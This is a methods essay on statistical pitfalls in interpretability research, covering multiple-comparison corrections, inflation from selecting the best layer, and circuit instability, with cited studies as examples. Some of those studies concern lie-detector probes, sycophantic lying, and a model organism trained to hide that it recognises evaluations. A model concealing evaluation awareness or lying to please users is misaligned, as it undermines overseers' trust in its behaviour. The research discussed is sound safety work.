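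In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), which used 200 shuffles, the probe scores for all five representations had the smallest possible p-value, 1/201 ≈ 0.00498. With two tests per representation, a Bonferroni correction would require 0.05/10 = 0.005, which these results barely meet. With an eleventh test, none of them could have passed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the effect of deleting a direction from a network's activations with the effect of deleting 500 random ones, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Holm's correction over eight primary tests raises this minimum to 0.016 for the strongest result. A corrected p-value of 0.016 in such a study may therefore reflect the number of random directions rather than the strength of the evidence.

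*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) set a much stricter limit of 1% on the overall error rate across 120 permutation tests. To count as significant, each test then needs a p-value of at most 0.01/120, which requires at least 11,999 shuffles.

Running the shuffles takes little compute for some probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, points out that a linear regression probe's predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so the researcher computes it once per layer and split, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut. The researcher could run the shuffles with linear regression instead, but would then have to use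 linear regression for the real scores too.

### The price in sample size

The number of questions needed grows slowly as the threshold gets stricter. The table shows this number, calculated with the formula for one probe against chance, assuming a true accuracy of 60%, a one-sided test and 80% power.

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 153 |
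| 8 | 0.00625 | 276 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 357 |
| 96 | 0.00052 | 422 |
| 480 | 0.0001 | 514 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 687 |

Correcting for 96 tests takes less than three times as many questions as a single test. The tails of the normal distribution are so thin that a significance threshold 96 times stricter only raises the cut-off from 1.64 to 3.28 standard deviations above chance.

Correction can still seriously reduce power when the test set is fixed. With the correlation of 0.3 between wordings assumed earlier, the running example's 1,000 texts provide about as much information as 270 independent questions. A single test would then have a power of about 95%, but a Bonferroni correction for 96 tests would reduce it to about 50%. Raising it to 80% would take about 156 base questions.

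The maximum-statistic test recovers part of this loss. If the 96 scores were so strongly correlated that their maximum behaved like that of 10 independent tests, the researcher would need about 288 independent questions instead of 422. The reduction depends on the network, and the researcher can estimate it by running a pilot with shuffled labels.

A researcher who orders the tests in advance can avoid the loss of power that comes from using a stricter threshold for each one. The researcher lists the hypotheses by importance, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. A false positive can occur only if the first untrue hypothesis on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This works well when the researcher has a strong expectation about the order, for example that the middle layers carry the clearest signal. But if the first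 hypothesis on the list fails its test, none of the others can count as confirmed.

### Two studies that explain their corrections

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) write, "Families group tests by their claims, not by convenience." They asked whether a model given a plain question behaves more like it does when told to reason step by step, which gives a positive score, or when told to answer at once. Two models, two software setups and four datasets gave 16 primary tests, each on 50 questions. Two of the datasets, single-step arithmetic and simple factual questions, were controls that should need no hidden reasoning.

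Seven of the 16 tests were significant before Holm's correction, and six remained significant after it. All four results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had corrected p-values of at most 0.003. The test that lost significance was a control, whose p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.46.

That last change deserves some suspicion, because the correction removed a result that was awkward for the method. The risk in a control is missing an effect, and a stricter threshold increases that risk. The control score was 0.58, about 40% of the same model's score on GSM8K in the same setup. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant control is not evidence of a score near zero. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have tested directly whether the score was near zero.

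Singh and colleagues put their robustness checks in separate families, which makes sense because these checks don't give the main claim extra chances to succeed. The main result was still significant in all 24 versions that left out one of the score's six components. They also recalculated the score for all 63 subsets of the components. On GSM8K, between 84% and 91% of the subsets gave significant results before correction, and between 65% and 84% did after Holm's correction, depending on the model and setup. They add that correction doesn't change what a test measures. They ran each model once per question without randomness, so their p-values describe variation between questions, not between runs.

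Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, worked out how correcting for multiple comparisons affects sample size. He studied tiny networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. To find out which neurons depend on each other, he gradually suppressed one neuron and tested whether another's activation changed by more than a set margin. A network with 8 internal neurons has 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs to test. He then tested larger groups of neurons.

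His test ranks the changes across a set of inputs. If all the changes go in the same direction, the p-value for B inputs is 2⁻ᴮ, and it can't be lower. With a Bonferroni correction over m tests, nothing can be significant unless

B ≥ log₂(m/α)

Testing 56 pairs at α = 0.01 requires at least 13 inputs with correction, compared with 7 without it. With fewer than 13, the corrected analysis would find no connections, even in a network that had many.

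A good sample size is much larger than the minimum. If suppressing one neuron strongly affects another on half the inputs and not at all on the rest, the study needs about 70 inputs for even a 50% chance of detecting the connection. Bleher used 128 inputs, after finding that 512 gave the same set of connections in all eight cases he compared.

He also compared Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg, Benjamini-Yekutieli and no correction. With 512 inputs, all four gave the same connections, because the p-values of real and absent connections were several orders of magnitude apart. The choice of correction can therefore make no difference when the sample is large enough and the effects are clear. He notes that he applied the correction separately to pairs, triples and larger groups, so the error rate over the whole study is unknown. He also notes that untrained networks produced structures about as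 large as those of trained ones, which no p-value threshold would have revealed.

### Which error rate to control

Family-wise control limits the chance of making even one false claim, while false discovery control limits the expected share of claims that are false. Suppose that half of the 96 combinations have a true accuracy of 60%, the other half have no real effect, and the test set has 158 independent questions. With Bonferroni's method, the researcher would find about 10 of the 48 real effects on average and almost never a false one. With Benjamini-Hochberg, they would find about 31 on average, along with slightly less than one false positive.

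The better choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. False discovery control suits a researcher who is screening layers to decide where to run more demanding experiments, because a false lead wastes one follow-up, while a missed layer may never be tested again. Family-wise control is worth the loss of power when the result is a headline claim, such as that layer 20 encodes correctness, because other teams may build a monitoring tool on it and even one false claim could do harm.

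The false discovery rate describes the whole list of significant results, so it doesn't apply to any single result on it. It is also an average over repeated studies. When neighbouring layers have nearly the same scores, false positives occur in clusters, so a researcher may get none in most studies and a dozen in another.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is also easier to manipulate than Holm's. Suppose the researcher adds eight tests that are certain to succeed, such as probes for whether a question contains a number, to the eight tests above. The p-value of 0.041 now ranks 14th of 16, its limit rises to 14 × 0.05/16 ≈ 0.044, and it becomes significant. Under Holm's method, the extra tests change nothing, because once they have passed, the limits for the original eight are the same as before.

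### Whether families are arbitrary

Critics of correction object that nobody can say where a family of tests ends. If 96 tests belong together, the same reasoning could include every test in the paper, or every test the laboratory has ever run. They also object that researchers who can choose the boundaries can split a large family into small ones until a result is significant.

Tying the family to a claim answers most of this. The laboratory's other tests could not have supported the claim that some layer encodes correctness, so they don't belong in its family. Different claims about the same data can still need different families. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared how well different layers of a language model predict activity in 416 brain regions, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg over the regions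 separately for each pair of layers. That suits a claim about one particular pair. But a model with 12 layers has 66 pairs, and even if no layers differed anywhere, about three of those pairs could be expected to show at least one significant region. A claim that some pair of layers differs somewhere would need one family covering all pairs and regions.

Deciding which tests to correct together is partly a matter of judgement. The researcher could treat the three extraction methods as three families of 32 tests, each family with a 5% error rate, and the chance of at least one false positive across all three could then be as high as 15%. Using separate families is defensible if the paper makes a separate claim about each method, but not if the abstract reports whichever method worked.

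If a paper reports every uncorrected p-value, readers can check how much it matters which tests are corrected together. Singh and colleagues report theirs, and correcting their eight controls separately from their other eight tests would leave the same six results significant. The choice also has a modest effect on planning, since enlarging a family from 32 tests to 96 raises the required sample from 357 to 422 questions. If a finding's significance depends on which tests are grouped with it, the evidence for it is weak, and testing more questions would help more than debating the grouping.

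## What choosing the best layer does to the reported score

Correcting for 96 tests reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that some layer carries the information, but it does not correct the score. If layer 20 was chosen because its 66% was the highest of many noisy scores, it will usually score lower on a new set of questions.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because sweeping the layers is routine. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which probes two older language models for social bias, recommends scanning the layers of every model, since a scan takes one pass through the network and a handful of probe fits. On this view, the layer is a setting to tune like any other. Neuroscientists criticize reporting the best result of such a search as circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the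 same data first to choose what to measure and then to test it. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory recall, credits the warning to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who published *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* in 2009.

The two views conflict only if researchers use the same questions to choose the layer and to compute its score. They can do this without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

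### How large the inflation is

If no layer carries any information and the researcher tests one probe per layer on 200 questions, each score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) ≈ 3.5 points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above chance, or about 57%. With all 96 combinations of layer and extraction method, the highest score is on average 2.49 standard deviations above chance, or about 59%.

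The chance errors in real layers' scores are partly shared, because an easy set of questions raises every score together. Choosing the best layer inflates its reported score only through the errors specific to each layer.

Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one of two layers' probes is right. For layers of equal accuracy, the difference between two scores has variance d/n, and each layer's own luck contributes half of that. The expected inflation is therefore

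inflation ≈ c × √(d / 2n)

where c is 2.07 for 32 layers and 2.49 for 96 combinations. Probes that guess independently disagree in this sense on half the questions, which gives the 57% and 59% above. The table shows the inflation in percentage points for 32 equally good layers.

| Test questions | d = 50% | d = 10% | d = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
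| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If one layer is clearly better than the rest, the inflation is even smaller, because noise rarely changes which layer scores highest.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the effect in 16 models. The researchers probed 12 layers of each model for properties such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task, and compared the peak score over layers with the score of a layer chosen on other examples. The peak was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. The formula gives 1.3 points for 12 equally good layers with d = 10%, so the measured differences are about what we would expect from strongly correlated layers.

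### Which layer is best

A study can report nearly the right score even when it picks the wrong layer. Suppose a probe on layer 20 has a true accuracy 1 percentage point higher than a probe on layer 19, and exactly one of the two probes is right on 10% of questions. With 200 test questions, layer 19 will score higher almost 30% of the time and tie in another 8%. Someone who wants a working detector can use either layer, but a claim about where the network represents correctness would change from one sample to the next.

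In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks the model prefers. The correlation between predictions and measured preferences peaked at layer 32 for one token and layer 29 for another. Both peaks were on a broad plateau from layer 26 to layer 35, which describes the result better than either peak layer does.

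A researcher can make such a range precise with a confidence set, which lists every layer that the data cannot rule out as the best. The following procedure tests each layer j in turn:

1. Score all layers on the same test questions, and record how far layer j falls short of the highest score.
2. Resample the base questions with replacement and score every layer on the same draw.
3. For each other layer, calculate how much its lead over layer j has grown compared with the real data. Keep the largest of these changes.
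4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times, and find the value that only 5% of the largest changes exceed.
5. Keep layer j in the set if its shortfall is no larger than that value.

The set includes the truly best layer in about 95% of repeated studies. It needs no further correction for 32 layers, because it misses the best layer only if the test of that layer wrongly excludes it. If every pair of layers has d = 10%, the limit is about 2.8 points with 1,000 questions, so when the peak score is 68%, the set includes every layer that scores at least 65.2%. With 10,000 questions, the limit falls to about 0.9 points. Like the sample-size formulas, the procedure treats the trained probes as fixed.

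*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a simpler rule, listing every layer whose score is within one standard deviation of the peak, as measured across five folds. This takes no extra computing, but its error rate is unknown because the spread of one layer's fold scores doesn't measure the uncertainty in the difference between two layers. The rule was still useful for identifying an unsupported peak when the probe predicted whether a small model would answer 153 obscure questions correctly. The range covered nearly the whole network, and the paper makes no claim about depth from that result.

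### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer using one set of questions and score it once on another. This leaves fewer questions for training and testing, and if the selection set is small, the chosen layer may be a poor one.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared choosing a layer by its test score with choosing it on validation data, in models of EEG (electrical brain activity recorded at the scalp). Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, the layer with the best test score beat the layer chosen on validation data by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer chosen by test score seemed to beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer.

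Inflation explains only part of those differences. On an Alzheimer's disease dataset with 159 test recordings from four people, the test peak was only 0.006 above the output layer, while the layer chosen on validation data was 0.139 below it. Nobody selected the output layer for its score, so selection cannot have inflated the peak much relative to it. Most of the gap probably comes from a bad choice on the validation data.

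*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had the same problem. Its validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer model Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, which were weak or near chance on most evaluations. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen by a second procedure based on role-play, and an appendix reports results for the early layers.

Cross-validation within the training set makes it possible to choose a layer without setting aside questions for that purpose. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers this way, without using its evaluation sets. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also picks the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, then refits the probe on all the samples. The highest AUROC is a sensible basis for the choice, but it tends to overstate how well the refitted probe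 will do, so an unbiased test of that probe needs other samples.

If there are too few questions for a fixed test set, the researcher can use nested cross-validation. They set aside one of five folds, run cross-validation on the other four to choose the layer, refit the chosen probe on those four and score it once on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each fold. For the running example, with four inner folds, this takes about 9,600 fits, or under three hours at one second each. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the average score describes the whole procedure of picking a layer and probing it, not layer 20 specifically.

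A researcher who takes the layer from another model or dataset doesn't need to use any questions to choose it, but the best depth may differ. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight combinations of model and bias type, so a middle layer borrowed from elsewhere would often have been the wrong choice.

Reporting the score at every layer takes only extra space. *The Reference Matters* (2026) compares two methods that predict properties of a network from the weights of a single layer. It reports their median and minimum accuracy over the central 70% of layers, and the share of those layers on which each method does better. This avoids picking a best layer, though the researcher still has to fix the range in advance.

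The maximum-statistic test repeats the layer selection inside every permutation. It doesn't require holding out any questions, but it takes many refits and corrects only the p-value, leaving the reported score unchanged. Subtracting the average inflation of the shuffled runs from that score would often correct too much, because every layer in those runs is equally uninformative and the best one is selected purely by chance.

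### How recent studies made the choice

Gilg and colleagues chose the layer and token on a held-out split and scored their probes on separate tasks. They also tested whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changes which task the model picks. For this test, they chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 pairs. They disclose that two pairs appeared in both sets and that 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. This overlap hardly matters, since the intervention raised how often the model chose the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%. Layer 23 is well below the layers where the probes predicted best, so the best layer depends on what the researcher measures.

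Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put a marker in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then tested whether probes built on the original model could predict the marker. For each of ten probes at eleven token positions, they chose the layer where the probe best predicted an AI judge's labels of the original model's reasoning, and kept that layer fixed for the main test. They made this choice on prompts from benchmarks that the main test did not use, so the main scores did not influence it.

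The frozen layers vary widely. One probe uses layer 63 at the start of the user's message, layer 9 at the start of the reasoning and layer 36 a quarter of the way through. The information may move between layers, or the selection may be noisy. A layer that suits the original model may be wrong for the retrained one, which would make the probes look worse than they are.

Even with the layer frozen, Donnelly and colleagues used the main test to identify the strongest of ten probes and the strongest position. The reported median AUROC of 0.661 is for that probe at that position. This selection favours the probes, so it does not undermine the paper's conclusion that they are unreliable.

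The same study shows why researchers should choose the best setting for the baseline as well as for the method being tested. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 ways of reading its answers, and the best scored 0.632. A copy without that training scored 0.362 when read in the same way. When they instead used the best way of reading that copy's answers, it scored 0.580, which reduced the oracle's advantage from 0.27 to 0.05.

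Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tuned the layer, the type of probe and the choice of tokens to maximise how well a probe trained on one domain worked on the others. They did this on FLEED, their collection of true and false statements from five domains, so their transfer scores within FLEED come from datasets they also used for tuning. They did not tune on the data for their tests of sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on FLEED scored only about 0.55 on those tests, and tuning on FLEED cannot have inflated that score. The tuning could have led them to a layer that works poorly for sycophancy, but they also plot the transfer at every layer they recorded.

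### When the choice decides the result

The choice of layer may hardly matter when effects are strong. In the easier of the two settings in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, every layer had an AUROC near 1. In the harder one, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The best layer can never score below the last one, so luck could account for much of a 0.9-point gain but is less likely to explain a 6-point gain.

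In the running example, a peak of 60% over 96 combinations is little evidence of a signal with 200 questions, because independent guesses would produce a peak of about 59%. With 10,000 questions, independent guesses would produce a peak of about 51%, so a peak of 60% would be clear evidence of a signal.

Selection matters more when the probe is compared with a good baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares a probe on the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that see only the prompt, and warns that this slightly favours the probe even if the activations add nothing. In predicting whether the model Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, the probe led by 7.4 points on 549 questions, which is probably too much for selection to explain.

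In predicting correct answers to 296 questions about events before the model's training data ended, the probe led by 3.0 points. If the 29 layers were equally good and had d = 10%, choosing the best one would raise the probe's score by about 2.6 points, though choosing the best of four baselines would offset part of this. The paper treats the lead as within the noise. Choosing the layer on other questions would remove the probe's advantage from selection, but detecting a true lead of 3 points with 80% power would take about 680 questions, even if exactly one of the two classifiers were right on only 10% of them.

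## Whether sampling or method moves the results more

A researcher with another day of computing time could test the same probe on more questions, which is the better use of the day if most of the uncertainty comes from sampling. If the score depends mainly on choices such as the token or layer, it is better to try other ways of building the probe.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Sampling error shrinks as the test set grows, while the difference between two methods settles at its true size. With accuracy p on n independent questions, sampling alone gives the score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This equals a method effect of size s when

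n = p(1 − p) / s²

At 60% accuracy, a 10-point method effect equals the standard error of a test with 24 questions. A 3-point effect equals the standard error at about 270 questions, and a 1-point effect at 2,400. For each effect size, the method moves the results more than sampling does once the test has more questions than that. The disagreement therefore depends on how large method effects are, which several studies have measured.

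### Circuits on resampled data

The most detailed measurements are of circuits rather than probes. A circuit is a set of a network's components and connections (edges) that together produce a particular behaviour. Causal mediation analysis measures how much an edge matters by replacing its value with the one it would have on an altered input, leaving everything else alone, and recording how the output changes.

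Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits behind three behaviours: naming the indirect object of a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. They used gpt2-small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each pairing of model and behaviour, they repeated the whole search on each of 100 bootstrap datasets. The search used EAP-IG, which approximates causal mediation analysis with gradients because the exact calculation is slow.

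Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of 25 edges that share 18 have about this index (18/32). The circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs, averaged 0.44. The researchers also ran the search on newly generated datasets.

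| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object | gpt2-small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
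| Verb agreement | gpt2-small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 0.8. Only one of the eight rows meets this threshold, and that circuit has a single edge.

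The paraphrasing test left out the verb task. On the five rows for the other two tasks, the average overlap was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling looks by far the most disruptive. That is odd, because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the first two averages should be close. The error for Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects also falls from 0.66 with the bootstrap to 0.15 with new datasets. The datasets probably differed in something besides random sampling, perhaps their size, so I would not read the bootstrap overlap as a pure measure of sampling error.

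Single-edge scores also vary from input to input. In gpt2-small, where exact causal mediation analysis was computationally feasible, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP, a simpler gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the standard errors to about 5% and 10% of the mean, although edges near the cut-off will still fall above it in some samples and below it in others. But averaging over more inputs cannot correct EAP's tendency to give smaller scores than the exact calculation.

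### The same circuits under other methods

Méloux and colleagues then held the data fixed and ran the search in seven configurations. These differed in the gradient approximation, how they combined an edge's scores across inputs, and what they substituted for the edge's normal value. They compared each result with the median circuit of the seven. The table shows the average for the other six configurations next to the bootstrap overlap, both for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

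| Task | Overlap between bootstrap circuits | Overlap of other configurations with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The columns are nearly identical but don't measure quite the same thing. A median circuit usually overlaps more with the other circuits than those circuits overlap with one another, so comparing all pairs of configurations would probably give lower numbers. So in this model, changing the method alters the circuit about as much as resampling the data does, and perhaps somewhat more.

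The largest disagreement on the later-year task came from combining scores by their median instead of their sum while also substituting values from an altered input instead of average values. The resulting circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three edges. Yet their errors are 0.20 and 0.19, and six of the seven configurations fall in that range. The method changed which edges the search reported but had little effect on how well they reproduced the model's answers.

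### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Low overlap matters less if the different edges carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the input tokens were in the model's training data. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C the model should continue with D. They used five conditions, which were four frequency bands and a control that sampled tokens by frequency. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

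The circuits differed by band, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that conclusion in three ways:

- They tested the edges specific to one band on the other bands, where these edges also improved performance.
- They kept only the edges that most bands had in common. In every model above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
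- They swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable.

Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits, so a difference between two bands is weak evidence of specialisation unless it is larger than the difference between repeats.

The study gives some reason to trust this negative finding. Depending on the model, the transfer test had 80% power to detect an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 on a circuit's own band. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed in six of these models that the two rules relied on different components, and the same search and tests detected the difference. A smaller study of verb agreement gave results consistent with those from the copying task. These results do not rule out specialisation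 by token position or within a component.

When scoring a circuit, some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component that starts a selected edge, while others keep only the selected edges. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between circuits.

The unstable circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, however, may not be equivalent to one another. Many of their Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of inputs, and two circuits with the same error rate can fail on different inputs. Running each circuit on the data that produced the others would test whether they are equivalent.

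### Token position and pooling in probes

Whether a probe finds anything can depend on which token it reads. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between near-term and long-term options. Their best probe reached 99.2% accuracy, at layer 26. They also plotted layer 31's activations at the four tokens that mark the change from the user's turn to the assistant's. The activations for near-term and long-term choices overlap heavily at the first token and separate cleanly by the fourth. A researcher who read the activations three tokens too early could therefore conclude that the layer barely encodes the preference, although overlap in a plot of a few dimensions doesn't prove that a probe would fail.

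Choosing between the last token and a summary of all tokens usually matters less. Sadeghi and Becker compared three ways of probing the same texts in three models. The last-token method uses only the last token's vector. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens and refits the probe, while max pooling scores every token with the last-token probe and keeps the highest score. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

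| Property | Model | Last token | Change with mean pooling | Change with max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.016* | −0.051* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092* |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013* | −0.101* |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043* |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054* |

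Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after Holm's correction over 18 comparisons. Mean pooling was slightly but significantly worse for truthfulness in two models and made no significant difference in the other four cases. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is present throughout a review.

Max pooling lost up to 0.10, but this comparison is partly unfair to it. Sadeghi and Becker trained the probe on last tokens and then applied it to every token, where the activations follow different distributions, and the loss reflects that mismatch. A probe trained on all token positions might do better, but they did not test one.

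### When a small difference grows

Two methods that score alike on familiar data can differ widely on new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. They scored the probes by prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as the answers the probe predicts are least reliable are discarded. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 for a random one.

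Averaging over the response tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and the last response token scored 0.57. When the probes had trained only on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Across this shift and a milder one, where the training data still included the same task, the mean scores were 0.27 and 0.20. The last token therefore did about as well as averaging under the milder shift, and averaging's advantage comes from the harder one.

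Stacey and colleagues used one random seed for their main results. In a check with five seeds on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.01 on familiar data and 0.05 after training on a different task, averaged over three datasets. The gap of 0.01 between the two readings is well within the variation between seeds. If other probes vary by similar amounts, the gap of 0.16 is about three standard deviations, since the main scores average over two models. Scores on single datasets vary far more. On one, a final-layer probe scored −0.33 with the original seed and −0.02 on average over five.

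### Choosing an intervention

Causal probing uses a probe to change a property in the activations and then checks whether the model's output changes. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared six ways of doing this in BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the intended property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. Selectivity measures how well it leaves another property alone, the number of a different noun just before the verb. Separately trained probes measure both, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

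R = 2CS / (C + S)

| Final-layer method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches them, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Each method has a strength setting, and the table reports each method at the setting where it is most reliable. Stronger interventions change the target more fully but do more collateral damage. The standard errors are below 0.002, so more test sentences would not change the ranking. The ranking does depend on the layer, since the nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

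AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, yet their reliability differs by 0.37. Canby and colleagues suspect that removing number causes the problem, because no English sentence has a subject without number. The probes used to measure the result were not trained on such activations, so some of INLP's low completeness may come from the measurement.

### Which choices matter, and which are free

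The table groups measured effects by size. The scales differ, so 0.01 of AUROC is not equivalent to 0.01 of a prediction-rejection ratio.

| Effect | Choice | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| About a point | Mean pooling or last token, familiar data | Up to 0.016 AUROC |
| A few points | Any of the sampled layers from three-eighths of the depth upward | Up to 0.04 AUROC |
| Four to ten points | Max pooling with a last-token probe | 0.04 to 0.10 AUROC |
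| Seven points or more | Layer at one-eighth of the depth instead of the best | 0.07 to 0.29 AUROC |
| Seven points or more | Plain difference of means instead of one adjusted for the spread within each class | 0.60–0.89 AUROC instead of 0.96–0.98 |
| Can change the conclusion | Final instead of middle layer, after training on another task | −0.05 instead of 0.25, prediction-rejection ratio |
| Can change the conclusion | Training labels for long answers | −0.08 instead of 0.39, prediction-rejection ratio |
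| Can change the conclusion | Keeping all outgoing connections of a circuit's components | Up to 85 points of accuracy |

The AUROC figures come from Sadeghi and Becker, the ratios from Stacey and colleagues, and the last row from Bayat Makou and colleagues.

Some of these differences are errors and should not count as uncertainty about the result. If the researcher planned to read the last token of the prompt but the script reads an earlier one, the score is wrong, and the researcher should correct it. Including both scores in a multiverse analysis would present a bug as a reasonable choice of method. It is also an error to claim that particular edges suffice when the test kept many others.

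Other choices change the question an experiment answers. Stacey and colleagues trained probes for long answers on either an automatic consistency score or another language model's judgement, then evaluated both on the consistency score. The probes trained on the judge's labels scored near chance, perhaps because the two labels measure different things. Méloux and colleagues found different circuits when they varied the amount of noise in the altered input. Those circuits need not conflict, because an edge that matters under a small disturbance may not matter under a large one. Switching a property and removing it also answer different questions. Results from such options belong side by side, with a separate claim for each.

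If the claim is only that the activations carry the property, researchers can use either mean pooling or the last token. They can also choose any middle layer and any standard way of fitting a linear probe, provided they choose before anyone has seen validation scores. On familiar data, the choice of pooling and the exact middle layer change the score by a few points at most. With 158 test questions, the sampling error is about 4 points, so researchers should usually collect more questions first. With several thousand, they would learn more by varying the method, particularly how they fit the probe, and by testing on unfamiliar data.

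### A design that would settle it

None of these studies divides the total variation between sampling and method. Méloux and colleagues name a finer split of the variance as future work. It takes a crossed experiment, in which the researcher draws several datasets and runs every method on every one. The score of method m on dataset r is then

score = μ + D_r + M_m + I_rm

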